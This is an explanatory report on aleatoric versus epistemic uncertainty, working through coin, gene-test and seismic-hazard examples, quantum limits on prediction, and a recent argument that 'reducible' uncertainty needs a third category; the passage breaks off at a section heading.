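# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and which kinds greater intelligence can reduce

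## Two kinds of uncertainty and the numbers given to them

A forecaster can be unsure of an outcome because it depends on chance, or because the forecaster does not know something. Statisticians call uncertainty from chance aleatoric, after *alea*, the Latin for a dice game, and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic, after the Greek for knowledge. Most real predictions involve both.

One bettor has a coin she knows is fair. Another has a bent coin and no idea how far or which way it is bent. Both should put the chance of heads at one half. Now suppose each tosses their coin ten times and gets eight heads. The first bettor puts the result down to luck and still answers one half, but the second should raise his estimate. If he began by treating every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" as equally credible, his chance of heads on the next toss is now three quarters.

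*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), the field's standard survey, uses a similar pair of coins to show that a single probability hides the difference. It quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who called not knowing the chances and knowing that they are equal "two quite different states of knowledge". The difference has no practical effect for a bettor who must bet immediately, and Bayesian statisticians often cite this as a reason to ignore it. It matters when the bettor can decline the bet or postpone it to find out more.

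### Probability and Bayes' rule

"Probability" can mean a long-run frequency, such as the share of heads that a coin would settle down to if tossed forever. It can also mean a degree of belief, which can apply to things that never repeat. For example, someone who cannot remember the capital of Liberia can give Monrovia a probability of 60%, although no frequency is involved. In *It's all in your head*, a physics paper on how to judge theories, Fowlie (2026) takes the view that probabilities always describe belief, whatever caused the uncertainty. Fowlie draws on the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who went further and declared that probability does not exist.

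Readers can use the numbers without settling that dispute, because a theorem of de Finetti's connects the two meanings. If an agent regards the tosses as interchangeable and knows the long-run frequency of heads but nothing else relevant, its degree of belief in heads on the next toss must equal that frequency.

Bayes' rule governs how degrees of belief change with evidence. For a hypothesis M and data D:

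P(M | D) = P(D | M) × P(M) / P(D)

P(M) is the prior, the probability of M before seeing the data. P(M | D) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(D | M) is the probability of the data if M is true, and P(D) is their probability averaged over all the hypotheses.

A drawer holds two bent coins. One lands heads 80% of the time, the other 20%. Somebody draws one at random and tosses it, and it comes up heads. The posterior probability that it is the 80% coin is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.8. The chance of heads on its next toss is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, up from 0.5. The update is easier to do in odds, because each head multiplies the odds on the 80% coin by four and each tail divides them by four.

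### Entropy and the standard decomposition

To say how much of the bettor's uncertainty belongs to each kind, one needs a unit. The usual choice is Shannon entropy, which is the average surprise of an outcome. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a rare event is more surprising than a common one, and the entropy weights each surprise by how often it comes:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

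A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0. For the coin that lands heads 80% of the time, heads carries 0.322 bits of information and tails carries 2.322, so the entropy is their weighted average, 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits. A coin that lands heads 20% of the time has the same entropy.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the entropy of another. Before any toss, the bettor with the coin from the drawer faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome, since his chance of heads is one half. If somebody told him which coin he had, 0.722 bits would remain. The mutual information between the coin's identity and the outcome is the difference, 0.278 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so one toss also removes, on average, 0.278 bits of his uncertainty about which coin he has.

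Put together, these give the standard decomposition. Write Y for the outcome and Θ for the true description of the world, which here is the coin's identity:

H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

Total uncertainty equals the entropy the agent expects would remain if it learned the true description, plus the mutual information between the description and the outcome. Researchers treat the remaining entropy as the aleatoric part and the mutual information as the epistemic part. The table shows these quantities in bits for several states of knowledge.

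| What the bettor knows | Chance of heads | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| It is the 20% or the 80% coin, equally likely | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| The same, after one head | 0.68 | 0.904 | 0.722 | 0.182 |
| The same, after two heads | 0.76 | 0.787 | 0.722 | 0.065 |
| The same, after a head and a tail | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
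| It has two heads or two tails, equally likely | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

The bottom row covers plain questions of fact. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example is whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can remove that uncertainty by checking a dictionary.

Evidence shrinks the epistemic part on average, from 0.278 bits to 0.182 after one toss and 0.133 after two, but not every time. A head followed by a tail cancels out and leaves the bettor with the same beliefs he started with.

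The aleatoric column stays at 0.722 in this example because both coins are equally unpredictable. If the drawer instead held a fair coin and one that lands heads 90% of the time, the aleatoric figure would start at 0.734, the average of the two coins' entropies. A single tail would raise it to 0.911 by making the fair coin more likely, even though neither coin had changed. The "aleatoric" number is the agent's current estimate of how much chance there is, and that estimate can be wrong.

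The equation is a theorem of information theory, but the labels for its two terms are less well established. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) presents the split as a classical result, but describes the aleatoric and epistemic labels as a suggestion from the literature. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, traces the equation to Ash in 1965. It credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising it for this use in 2018, and Smith and Gal with popularising it the same year.

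In machine learning, the candidate descriptions are usually settings of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains the epistemic term as the drop in uncertainty that would come from knowing the parameters. No one can average over every possible setting of a large neural network, so practitioners often train a handful of networks separately and treat this "ensemble" as a sample. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction, the aleatoric part is the average of their individual entropies, and the remainder is epistemic. If one network gives a 20% chance that a scan shows a tumour and another gives 80%, the total is 1 bit, of which 0.278 is epistemic, as with the coin from the drawer. If both give 50%, the epistemic part is zero.

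All of these figures also depend on the prior. The 0.278 came from treating the two coins as equally likely, which was reasonable because somebody drew one at random. Often there is no random draw to justify the prior. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a cube whose side is somewhere between 0 and 2 centimetres. An agent who spreads belief evenly over the side length gives a probability of 1/2 to a side shorter than 1 centimetre. An agent who spreads belief evenly over the volume, from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres, gives it 1/8. Their answers differ by a factor of four, even though both agents claim to know nothing about the size within that range. Some researchers therefore represent ignorance by a set of probability distributions instead of one, though a set wide enough to express complete ignorance can make it impossible to learn anything from data. A single prior remains the common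 choice, and the numbers in this section assume one.

### Where the terms came from

The two words came to machine learning from engineers who assess the risk of rare disasters. According to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, a conference abstract, earthquake specialists have used the concepts widely since the 1980s. In that decade, two large American studies estimated how hard the ground might shake at given sites, and experts disagreed about what shaking to design for. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute then sponsored a seven-member committee to work out a common method. The committee's guidance, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), has a primer near the front on the two kinds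 of uncertainty.

The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, written by a review panel, gives the committee's definitions. Epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge of a phenomenon, and more data and research may reduce it over time. Aleatory uncertainty (the engineers' spelling) is inherent in a random phenomenon, and further study cannot reduce it. The panel doubted that most hazard studies needed to separate the two rigorously, given the effort and expertise required.

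Machine-learning researchers took up the distinction in the 2010s. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite work from 2014 that applied it to medical decisions, and a 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal that argued for it in deep learning. The motives included efficiency and safety, since a network can be very confident but wrong about an image unlike anything in its training data. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) lists the current uses: choosing which examples to learn from next, deciding when to withhold a prediction, and spotting inputs outside the training distribution.

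Machine learning researchers adopted the engineers' definitions along with the terms. Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as what "can be explained away given enough data", and many later papers write "epistemic (reducible)" and "aleatoric (irreducible)". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that defining epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind can contradict the mutual-information formula.

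### Thinking, sampling and looking elsewhere

Calling uncertainty "reducible" doesn't specify what an agent must do to reduce it. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) warn that describing epistemic uncertainty as reducible and aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible may look backwards to their readers. Machine-learning texts often equate aleatoric uncertainty with what scientists call statistical error, and epistemic uncertainty with systematic error. But running the same physics experiment for longer reduces the statistical error and leaves the systematic error unchanged. Duarte and colleagues attribute the conflict to a difference in viewpoint, since risk assessors were thinking about collecting different types of data and physicists about collecting more data from the same apparatus. The conflict also arises partly because people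 are predicting different things. A thousand more tosses give a very precise estimate of a coin's average but don't reduce the spread of single tosses around it.

This report distinguishes three actions an agent can take. It can think, which here means doing any computation on the data and beliefs it already has. It can collect more data of the same kind, or it can observe something different.

The bettor with the coin from the drawer could do any of them. Suppose he has a notebook recording twenty earlier tosses of this coin, fourteen of them heads, and has never worked out what they imply. He can do so without observing anything new. There were eight more heads than tails, so the odds that this is the 80% coin are four to the eighth power, or 65,536, to 1, and he should now put the chance of heads at almost exactly 0.8. De Finetti's list of reasons for being uncertain, as quoted by Fowlie,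 covers this case, since it includes an inability to do the necessary calculations even when one knows the laws.

Without a notebook, he can toss the coin again. Each toss reduces the 0.278 bits, by less and less on average, and doesn't change the 0.722. He can also stop tossing and inspect the coin. If the two coins are bent in opposite directions, one look tells him which he has and removes all 0.278 bits. Tossing and inspecting are two data sources, meaning two ways of collecting observations. Young's term for a data source is "acquisition class". Even if he knows which coin he holds, he will still predict one toss in five wrongly if he can see only the outcomes.

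Bayes' rule and the decomposition into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty account well for what a bettor learns by tossing and inspecting. Neither has a term for what a bettor learns by thinking, because both assume an agent that has already worked out everything its data imply, which a bettor with an unread notebook has not done.

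## How the dividing line depends on what is measured and modelled

People who watch the same coin toss can face different amounts of uncertainty about it. Someone who sees only the results can do no better than even odds, while someone with a high-speed camera trained on the tosser's thumb may do better. The seismic committee defined aleatory uncertainty as inherent in a random phenomenon, which doesn't obviously account for the difference the camera makes. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, the structural engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) tie the definition to the modeller instead. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none.

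Whether uncertainty is labelled aleatoric or epistemic depends on the modeller's situation, so the label can change when someone invents a new instrument. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen wrote that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote this line to support their view that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute.

If the dividing line depends on the modeller's foresight, a modeller with little imagination will have a great deal of aleatoric uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by fixing a list of input variables instead. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance in the outcome that remains at given values of those inputs, and counts everything else as epistemic. The true amount of aleatoric uncertainty is then the same for any two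 people with the same list, but it still depends on the list.

*Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers still often mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in their calculations, although the theory is well understood. The two often occur together, as they did with the bent coin. In one example from the paper, the wind on a building varies by chance, and engineers also have to estimate from past records how much it varies.

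### Adding a variable

Information theory has a simple rule for what happens when a modeller takes one more variable into account. Write Y for the outcome, X for the variables already in use and Z for the new one:

H(Y | X, Z) ≤ H(Y | X)

The average entropy of the outcome Y never rises when a forecaster who knows X also learns Z. The reduction equals the mutual information between Y and Z given X, which cannot be negative. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities can always ignore Z and do as well as before. The reduction is zero only if Y and Z are independent given X.

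Suppose that a disease strikes half of all patients and doctors cannot tell which half. Each patient's outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. A gene test then splits the patients into two equal groups, one in which 90% fall ill and one in which 10% do. The entropy in either group is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so the test removes 0.531 bits. It also lowers the error rate of the best possible predictor from 50% to 10%. This error rate, which statisticians call the "irreducible error", is irreducible only for a given set of variables.

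Before the test, the missing 0.531 bits were either aleatoric or epistemic, depending on whether the doctors' model included the gene.

| The doctors' situation | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gene is not in their model | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| The gene is in their model, but they have not tested this patient | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| They have tested this patient | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |

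The doctors in the top two rows would all give the same patient a 50% chance of illness. The only difference is that those in the second row know of something they could look up.

Gruber and colleagues make the same point with variances. The variance of an outcome given X equals the average variance that remains once Z is also known, plus the average squared error from leaving Z out. If illness counts as 1 and health as 0, the variance within each gene group is 0.09. Leaving the gene out makes the prediction wrong by 0.4, which adds a squared error of 0.16, so the variance before the gene test is 0.25.

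These are averages, and Gruber and colleagues stress that a new variable can increase the uncertainty about particular cases. Among 1,000 patients from the low-risk group, 100 will fall ill. If 100 of the 1,000 carry a second marker, and half of those carriers will fall ill compared with 50 of the other 900, then testing for the marker lowers the average entropy from 0.469 to 0.379 bits. For the carriers, however, entropy rises to 1 bit. A model without the second marker therefore understates how unpredictable their outcomes are.

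### Fewer cases in each group

All of this assumes that the doctors know the percentages, but in practice they have to estimate them from past patients, and each new variable splits those patients into smaller groups. Suppose they have records of 1,000 patients and start, like the bettor with the bent coin, by treating every rate of illness as equally credible. With everybody in one group, their epistemic uncertainty about the next patient's outcome is less than a thousandth of a bit. The gene test leaves about 500 patients in each group and roughly doubles that figure, to 0.0014 bits, but this increase is tiny compared with the 0.531 bits the test removes.

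Ten yes-or-no tests would create 1,024 groups, with about one patient in each. In a group with a single past patient the epistemic part is 0.197 bits, and in a group with none it is 0.279. The ten tests together might determine exactly who falls ill, but these doctors could not tell. They could pool the groups by assuming, for instance, that each test adds a fixed amount to the risk. That would make the estimates much steadier, but the assumption may be wrong.

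According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, describing each case by more features tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a more complicated model needs more data to fit. Total uncertainty still falls substantially if the added variable is informative and the data are plentiful, as with the gene test.

A simple earthquake model of a site in the eastern United States treats earthquakes as striking at random, at a constant average rate across a region. A detailed model describes the number, positions, orientations and stresses of individual faults. Geologists know little about those faults, so, as the National Academies panel observed, the two models give about the same total uncertainty and about the same average hazard. However, far more of the uncertainty in the detailed model is epistemic. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety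 Decision Making* (Liou and Abrahamson, 2024) describes aleatory variability as what comes from the earthquake effects that modellers leave out, and epistemic uncertainty as what scientists do not know about the effects they include.

Classifying uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic can affect how strong a building has to be. Engineers represent epistemic uncertainty by a band of hazard curves, and sometimes base decisions on the median or another curve in the band instead of the mean. Reclassifying uncertainty leaves the mean unchanged but shifts the other curves, so the panel warned that decisions based on them depend on an essentially arbitrary modelling choice. Liou and Abrahamson show that the common assumption that the true hazard lies inside the band is generally false for heavily simplified models, including those that apply one average pattern of shaking to every site.

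*Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* shows how changing only which variable is labelled epistemic affects the calculated probability of a leak. That probability depends on when damage starts and how fast it grows. Treating the starting time as epistemic gives very different upper and lower bounds from treating the growth rate as epistemic, but the mean is the same.

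### Dice, coins and earthquakes

A fair die is a standard textbook example of pure chance. If nobody records anything about the throw, the outcome has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.585 bits, and all of it is aleatoric. But the throw is a physical process. Gruber and colleagues point out that if someone could measure every relevant quantity, such as the die's starting position and rotation, the measurements would determine the outcome and no aleatoric uncertainty would remain. They conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can only be separated relative to a model and its data.

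For a coin, the physics is simple enough to write down. The mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an idealised coin that leaves the hand at upward speed u, spins end over end at ω turns per second, and comes down to the height it started from. Gravity, g, brings it back after 2u/g seconds, so:

number of turns = 2uω / g

A coin tossed upward at 2.45 metres per second is in the air for half a second. If it spins 40 times a second, it makes 20 full turns and lands with the same side up as it started. At 41 turns a second, it makes 20.5 turns and lands with the other side up. A 2.5% change in the spin rate, which is too small for a person to control reliably, reverses the result.

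A graph of coin-toss results, with speed on one axis and spin on the other, shows curved bands of heads alternating with bands of tails. According to the *Physics Today* article "Probability, physics, and the coin toss", the bands get thinner as the toss gets more vigorous, until any small patch of the graph contains equal amounts of heads and tails. The equation for the toss contains no chance, and the odds are even because a person's tosses are scattered over such a patch.

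Real coins also wobble, meaning that their axis of rotation drifts during flight. In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended Keller's analysis to such coins and found that they spend more time with their original side facing up. They measured the wobble in typical human tosses, using high-speed video and coins with ribbons attached, and predicted that a coin would land the way it started about 51% of the time. A 2009 experiment in Berkeley, in which two people tossed a coin 20,000 times each, did not settle the matter. The coin landed the way it started 10,231 times for the person who always started with heads up, but only 10,014 times for the person who always started with tails up.

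Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, therefore organised a much larger test. Forty-eight people tossed 44 kinds of coin a total of 350,757 times, filmed most of the tosses, and recorded which side was up before and after each one. The coins landed on the side they started on 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, so the coins were fair. The same-side bias varied a lot between people and shrank as they practised, perhaps because they learned to toss with less wobble.

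A bettor who sees which side of the coin faces up before the toss knows a variable that other bettors don't, but it helps very little. With a 50.8% chance that the coin lands the same way up as it started, the entropy is still 0.9998 bits, and a thousand one-dollar bets at even odds would win about $16 on average. To remove the remaining uncertainty, the bettor would have to measure the coin's speed and spin to within about one per cent, or control them. Diaconis and his colleagues controlled them with a spring-driven machine that, after careful adjustment, landed the coin the same way up every time.

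The label can also change from aleatoric to epistemic without anyone measuring anything. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric before the toss, but it becomes epistemic once the coin has landed under someone's hand, because the outcome is then fixed. The National Academies panel noted that a rational person would still accept the same bets as before.

The date of the next large earthquake on a fault is harder to classify. To find out how much it depends on chance, a forecaster would need to measure the position, density and stress of every sizeable piece of rock, which might mean taking the planet apart, and then simulate the planet as it was before. The simulation might show that chance plays almost no part in the date, or that the date depends on events at the scale of atoms, since small differences can grow quickly in chaotic systems. Nobody knows which, so forecasters have epistemic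 uncertainty about how much of their uncertainty is aleatoric.

The panel thought it reasonable to interpret the probabilities in hazard studies as mostly reflecting ignorance about the state of the Earth's crust and the laws that govern it. The seismic committee had conceded something similar, citing de Finetti among those who believe that all uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The panel concluded that the classification of seismic uncertainties is ambiguous unless one accepts de Finetti's view.

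### Uncertainty that no observer can remove

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace thought that apparent chance would always disappear on close enough measurement, in which case "aleatoric" would only ever mean "not measured yet". In an 1814 essay he imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and can analyse all of it. Nothing in the future or the past would be uncertain to such an intelligence. In the physics of Laplace's day, each complete state of the world has exactly one future. Even so, his intelligence needs complete measurements as well as unlimited powers of calculation.

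Radioactive decay is the usual counterexample. Technetium-99m, which hospitals use in scans, has a half-life of about six hours, so each nucleus has a 50% chance of decaying in the next six. A nucleus that has survived for a day has the same chance as one that has just formed. Physicists have found no property that distinguishes the nuclei that will decay soon, and in standard quantum theory no such property exists. If that is right, every observer, including Laplace's intelligence, has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given nucleus will decay in the next six hours.

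In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that the predictions of quantum theory are incompatible with a large class of explanations in which the theory is incomplete and each nucleus or particle carries an undiscovered property that fixes what it will do. The reason can be seen in a game whose two players sit too far apart to signal to each other before they answer. A referee asks each player question A or question B, at random, and each answers yes or no. They win if their answers match, unless both get question B, when they win if their answers differ.

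Suppose the players fix their answers in advance. To win whenever at least one of them gets question A, they need the first player's answer to A to match both of the second player's answers, and the first player's answer to B to match the second player's answer to A. All four answers are then the same, so the players lose when both get question B. Any set of prepared answers therefore loses on at least one of the four equally likely combinations of questions, and can't win more than 75% of the time. Players who base their answers on measurements of entangled particles, which share a single quantum state, can win about 85% of the time. Physicists have repeatedly beaten the limit on prepared answers in experiments, and in 2015 three groups did so while closing the main loopholes.

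Entangled particles therefore cannot have predetermined measurement results that depend only on nearby conditions, as long as the choice of measurements is independent of the particles' properties. Bell's theorem still allows a deterministic account in which one particle's behaviour depends instantly on which measurement is made on the other.

It also leaves open whether extra information might improve the odds slightly, for example from 50% to 60%. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner argue that it could not, in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (2011). Their proof uses a chain of possible measurements on an entangled pair, alternating between the two particles. Each measurement is in a slightly different direction from the one before, so neighbouring results nearly always agree. By the end of the chain the direction has reversed, so "up" has become "down".

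Suppose someone had information that made "up" more likely than "down" for the first measurement. From one link to the next, the probability of "up" can change by no more than the rate at which the two results disagree. The difference between the chance of "up" and the chance of "down" therefore cannot exceed the sum of these disagreement rates. With n links, quantum theory predicts that each rate is about (π/2n)², so the sum is about π²/4n. For 200 links the sum is 0.012, which means that on average the extra information could not move the chance of "up" more than 0.6 percentage points from one half. The limit approaches zero as the chain gets longer. Colbeck and Renner extend the result to other quantum measurements.

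The proof assumes that quantum theory gives the right statistics and that experimenters can choose their measurements freely. Colbeck and Renner's definition of a free choice also requires that it not influence the distant particle, even in ways that nobody could use to send a signal. That requirement is open to dispute, and David Bohm's 1952 version of quantum mechanics rejects it.

In Bohm's theory, every particle always has an exact position, and a wave guides it by a deterministic law that can depend instantly on distant particles. Laplace's intelligence would know these positions and could predict when a nucleus will decay. An observer inside the universe could not, because the theory's standard assumption is that the positions follow the usual quantum probabilities, which implies that no measurement can reveal them precisely enough to give better forecasts than those probabilities.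 The best available forecast for the nucleus is still 50%. If the assumption failed somewhere, better forecasts would be possible there, but nobody has found such a case.

The many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett's work in 1957, removes the randomness in another way. Every possible outcome happens in its own branch of the world, and each branch contains a version of the observer. An intelligence that knew the whole quantum state would know everything that will happen, but it could not tell an observer which single result she will see, because her successors will see all of them. After the measurement, but before she looks at the result, she does not know which branch she is in. That uncertainty is epistemic, and she can remove it by looking. Philosophers still argue over whether probability makes sense if every outcome happens, but defenders of many-worlds say that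 she should bet at the ordinary quantum odds before the measurement.

Physicists disagree about whether the decay is truly random, but they make the same forecast. If quantum theory is correct, some uncertainty is irreducible in practice for every observer inside the universe, whether it is called aleatoric or epistemic. Very little of the uncertainty about a coin in mid-air is of this kind, since a measurement accurate to about one per cent would usually be enough to predict how it lands.

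### Whether the reduction is worth its price

Most decision-makers stop measuring long before they reach a quantum limit, because measurement costs money. It is more useful for them to ask how much it would cost to reduce an uncertainty and how much that would improve their decisions.

The aleatoric and epistemic labels still have some use. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argue that they indicate which uncertainties a modeller may be able to reduce, and that ignoring them can hide dependence between events. Suppose a power plant has two backup pumps, each with a 10% chance of failing in an emergency. If the pumps fail independently, both fail in 1% of emergencies. If the 10% instead reflects doubt about whether their shared design works at all, the chance that both fail is 10%. An engineer who treats this doubt as independent chance will underestimate the risk of losing both pumps by a factor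 of ten.

In decision theory, the value of information is the expected payoff of the best decision made with the information, minus that of the best decision made without it. This value doesn't have to rise with the number of bits of uncertainty removed. In the gene test example, suppose that the disease costs $10,000 per case and that a preventive treatment costs $4,000 and always works. Without the test, the best policy is to treat everyone, at $4,000 each. With it, doctors can treat only the high-risk half and accept an average loss of $1,000 on each of the others, for an overall average of $2,500 per patient. The test is therefore worth up to $1,500 per patient. If the treatment cost only $500, doctors would treat everyone whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing, although it would still remove 0.531 bits.

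The National Academies panel argued that decisions about a building should consider how far the estimated hazard might move during the building's lifetime, not the total epistemic uncertainty today. If new research raises the estimate above a legal limit, the owner must pay a lot to strengthen the building, whereas a lower estimate saves the owner little. The owner can treat ignorance that nobody will resolve during the building's lifetime like chance, because it will not change the estimate.

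The same reasoning applies to the die. Suppose knowing how it will land is worth $100 to a player whose time is worth $25 an hour, and building and checking a model of the throw would take at least ten hours. The player would spend at least $250 to gain $100, so it makes sense to treat the die as random, even if physicists consider the throw predictable. If the player could use the same model in three such games, it would earn $300 and could be worth building. A faster thinker might need only one hour and could make a profit on a single game. Both would also need a way to measure the throw before the bets close.

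## Ignorance that more data of the same kind does not remove

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more data would remove, but most versions of this definition leave out a condition it depends on. According to *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), theory guarantees the reduction only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data cover the range of inputs well enough.

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) shows why the coverage of training data matters. Kendall and Gal trained a neural network to label the objects in street scenes, first with a quarter of the training photographs and then with all of them. The extra data cut the network's estimated epistemic uncertainty about new street scenes by 31%, but the estimate rose by 8% on photographs of indoor rooms, which the network had never trained on. They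 therefore made an exception to their definition for inputs unlike the training data. With a network that judges distances, however, extra outdoor data reduced the estimate for indoor rooms by two thirds.

These are approximate estimates from two image tasks. A much larger set of street scenes might eventually have helped with the rooms, but Young constructs a case in which no amount of data from the old source can help.

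### A hidden bit

The construction uses only two places, A and B. Somebody tosses a fair coin once and hides the result, J, which is 0 or 1. Every reading at A is a new fair coin toss, independent of J, while every reading at B equals J. A learner who knows these rules but not J has taken many readings at A and none at B, and must predict a reading at B.

Any particular record of n readings from A has probability 1/2ⁿ whether J is 0 or 1. Bayes' rule therefore leaves the odds on J at one to one, however large n is. The learner still gives each answer at B a 50% chance, so its uncertainty is still 1 bit.

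The standard formula counts that whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, because anyone who knew J could predict the reading at B with certainty. A single reading at B would remove that uncertainty.

In a noisy version, readings at B match J only 90% of the time. The one bit of uncertainty then splits into 0.469 bits aleatoric and 0.531 bits epistemic, as it did for the patients in the gene test. Young gives the epistemic part as 0.368 nats (one nat is 1.443 bits). The table shows how many bits of uncertainty remain, on average, after different readings.

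| Readings taken | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| A million at A | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| One at B | 0.680 | 0.469 | 0.211 |
| Two at B | 0.589 | 0.469 | 0.120 |
| Ten at B | 0.470 | 0.469 | 0.001 |

Young proves a general limit, under which the epistemic part is at most 0.6ᵏ nats after k readings at B. The 0.6 is 2√(0.1 × 0.9), which measures how much the two possible distributions of readings at B overlap. For ten readings the limit is 0.006 nats, or 0.009 bits, and the exact figure is lower.

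A real training set might contain a few readings from B. Any such overlap eventually removes the uncertainty, but this can take a very long time. If one reading in 10,000 comes from B, a learner with 1,000 readings has about a 10% chance of having at least one from B, and its epistemic uncertainty still averages 0.50 bits.

### Three parts instead of two

Young proves that no classification of uncertainty can agree with both the mutual-information measure and the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that vanishes with more training data.

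The proof uses the version without noise. The measure assigns the whole bit to epistemic uncertainty and none to aleatoric. But more training data never reduces the bit, so it is not epistemic under the definition. If those were the only two categories, the bit would have to be aleatoric, which contradicts the measure's value of zero for the aleatoric part.

Young's remedy is to divide the epistemic part according to what would remove it:

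- Sample-reducible uncertainty is what unlimited further data from the same source would remove.
- Mechanism-reducible uncertainty is what would remain after that, but would disappear with data from some other source.

Uncertainty can thus be divided into aleatoric, sample-reducible and mechanism-reducible parts. The 0.278 bits of uncertainty about the coin from the drawer were sample-reducible because enough tosses would identify the coin, although inspecting it was faster. The 0.531 bits about place B are mechanism-reducible for a learner whose data usually come from place A.

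Some ignorance might fit none of the three. For example, in Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, ignorance of the exact particle positions counts as epistemic under the formula, but no available source of data would reduce it.

### Reducible by which data?

Few researchers would defend the literal definition. Most would probably say they mean that data from some source could reduce the uncertainty. A reading at B would count, so on this view uncertainty about the hidden bit is reducible.

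Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) develop this view in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*. They define epistemic uncertainty as whatever experiments can reduce, and accept that the line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty then depends on which experiments are available. For example, a user might ask a language model for a post announcing a research job without specifying the length or tone. More training text would show what people usually want, but the model would have to ask to find out what this user wants. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that an earlier paper called this sort of uncertainty aleatoric while also recommending that the model ask for clarification, which makes little sense if aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible.

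Anyone who makes this defence accepts Young's main point, that "reducible" means nothing until we specify which sources of data are allowed. If every imaginable source is allowed, even direct observation of J, "reducible" adds nothing to the mutual-information formula. If only more of the usual training data is allowed, the counterexample applies.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) had already argued that how far uncertainty will fall depends on the process that generates the data. The paper treats the mutual information as only an estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, which can be badly wrong. For a learner who keeps sampling at A, the estimate is 1 bit in the noiseless case, but the true reduction is zero.

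According to Young, working systems still use the literal definition, even though few people would defend it in print. Some programs respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more cases from the usual source. Researchers also check a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it falls as the dataset grows, but a correct measure would fail this test on the hidden bit.

### Observations that raise epistemic uncertainty

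An observation can even increase the epistemic part. Suppose J and the outcome Y are independent fair coin tosses. Knowing J doesn't help predict Y, so all of the uncertainty about Y is aleatoric. If a sensor then reports whether the two coins match, anyone who learns J can work out Y. The mutual information between J and Y has risen from 0 to 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty about Y is now epistemic.

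The learner is no worse off, because its total uncertainty about Y is 1 bit both before and after the report. The report has turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty. Observing J, which did not help predict Y before the report, would now determine Y.

Young gives an exact formula for the average reduction in the epistemic part from an observation Z:

reduction = I(J; Z) − I(J; Z | Y)

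I(J; Z) is the information the observation gives about J. The term subtracted from it is the information the observation would give about J to someone who already knew the outcome. For the sensor, the first is 0 bits and the second is 1 bit, so the "reduction" is −1 bit.

Repeated tosses of a bent coin can't raise epistemic uncertainty on average, because they are related to one another only through the coin's bias. More data can raise it when the observation and the outcome are also connected in some other way. In one of Young's simulations, a learner predicts a smooth curve just outside the region it can sample. Its two hypotheses agree about the curve inside the region but disagree about how widely it varies outside. Going from 2 sampled points to 32 raised the epistemic part from 0.017 to 0.021 bits. Total uncertainty could not have risen on average, by the same rule that applied to adding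 a variable.

### Two explanations of the same records

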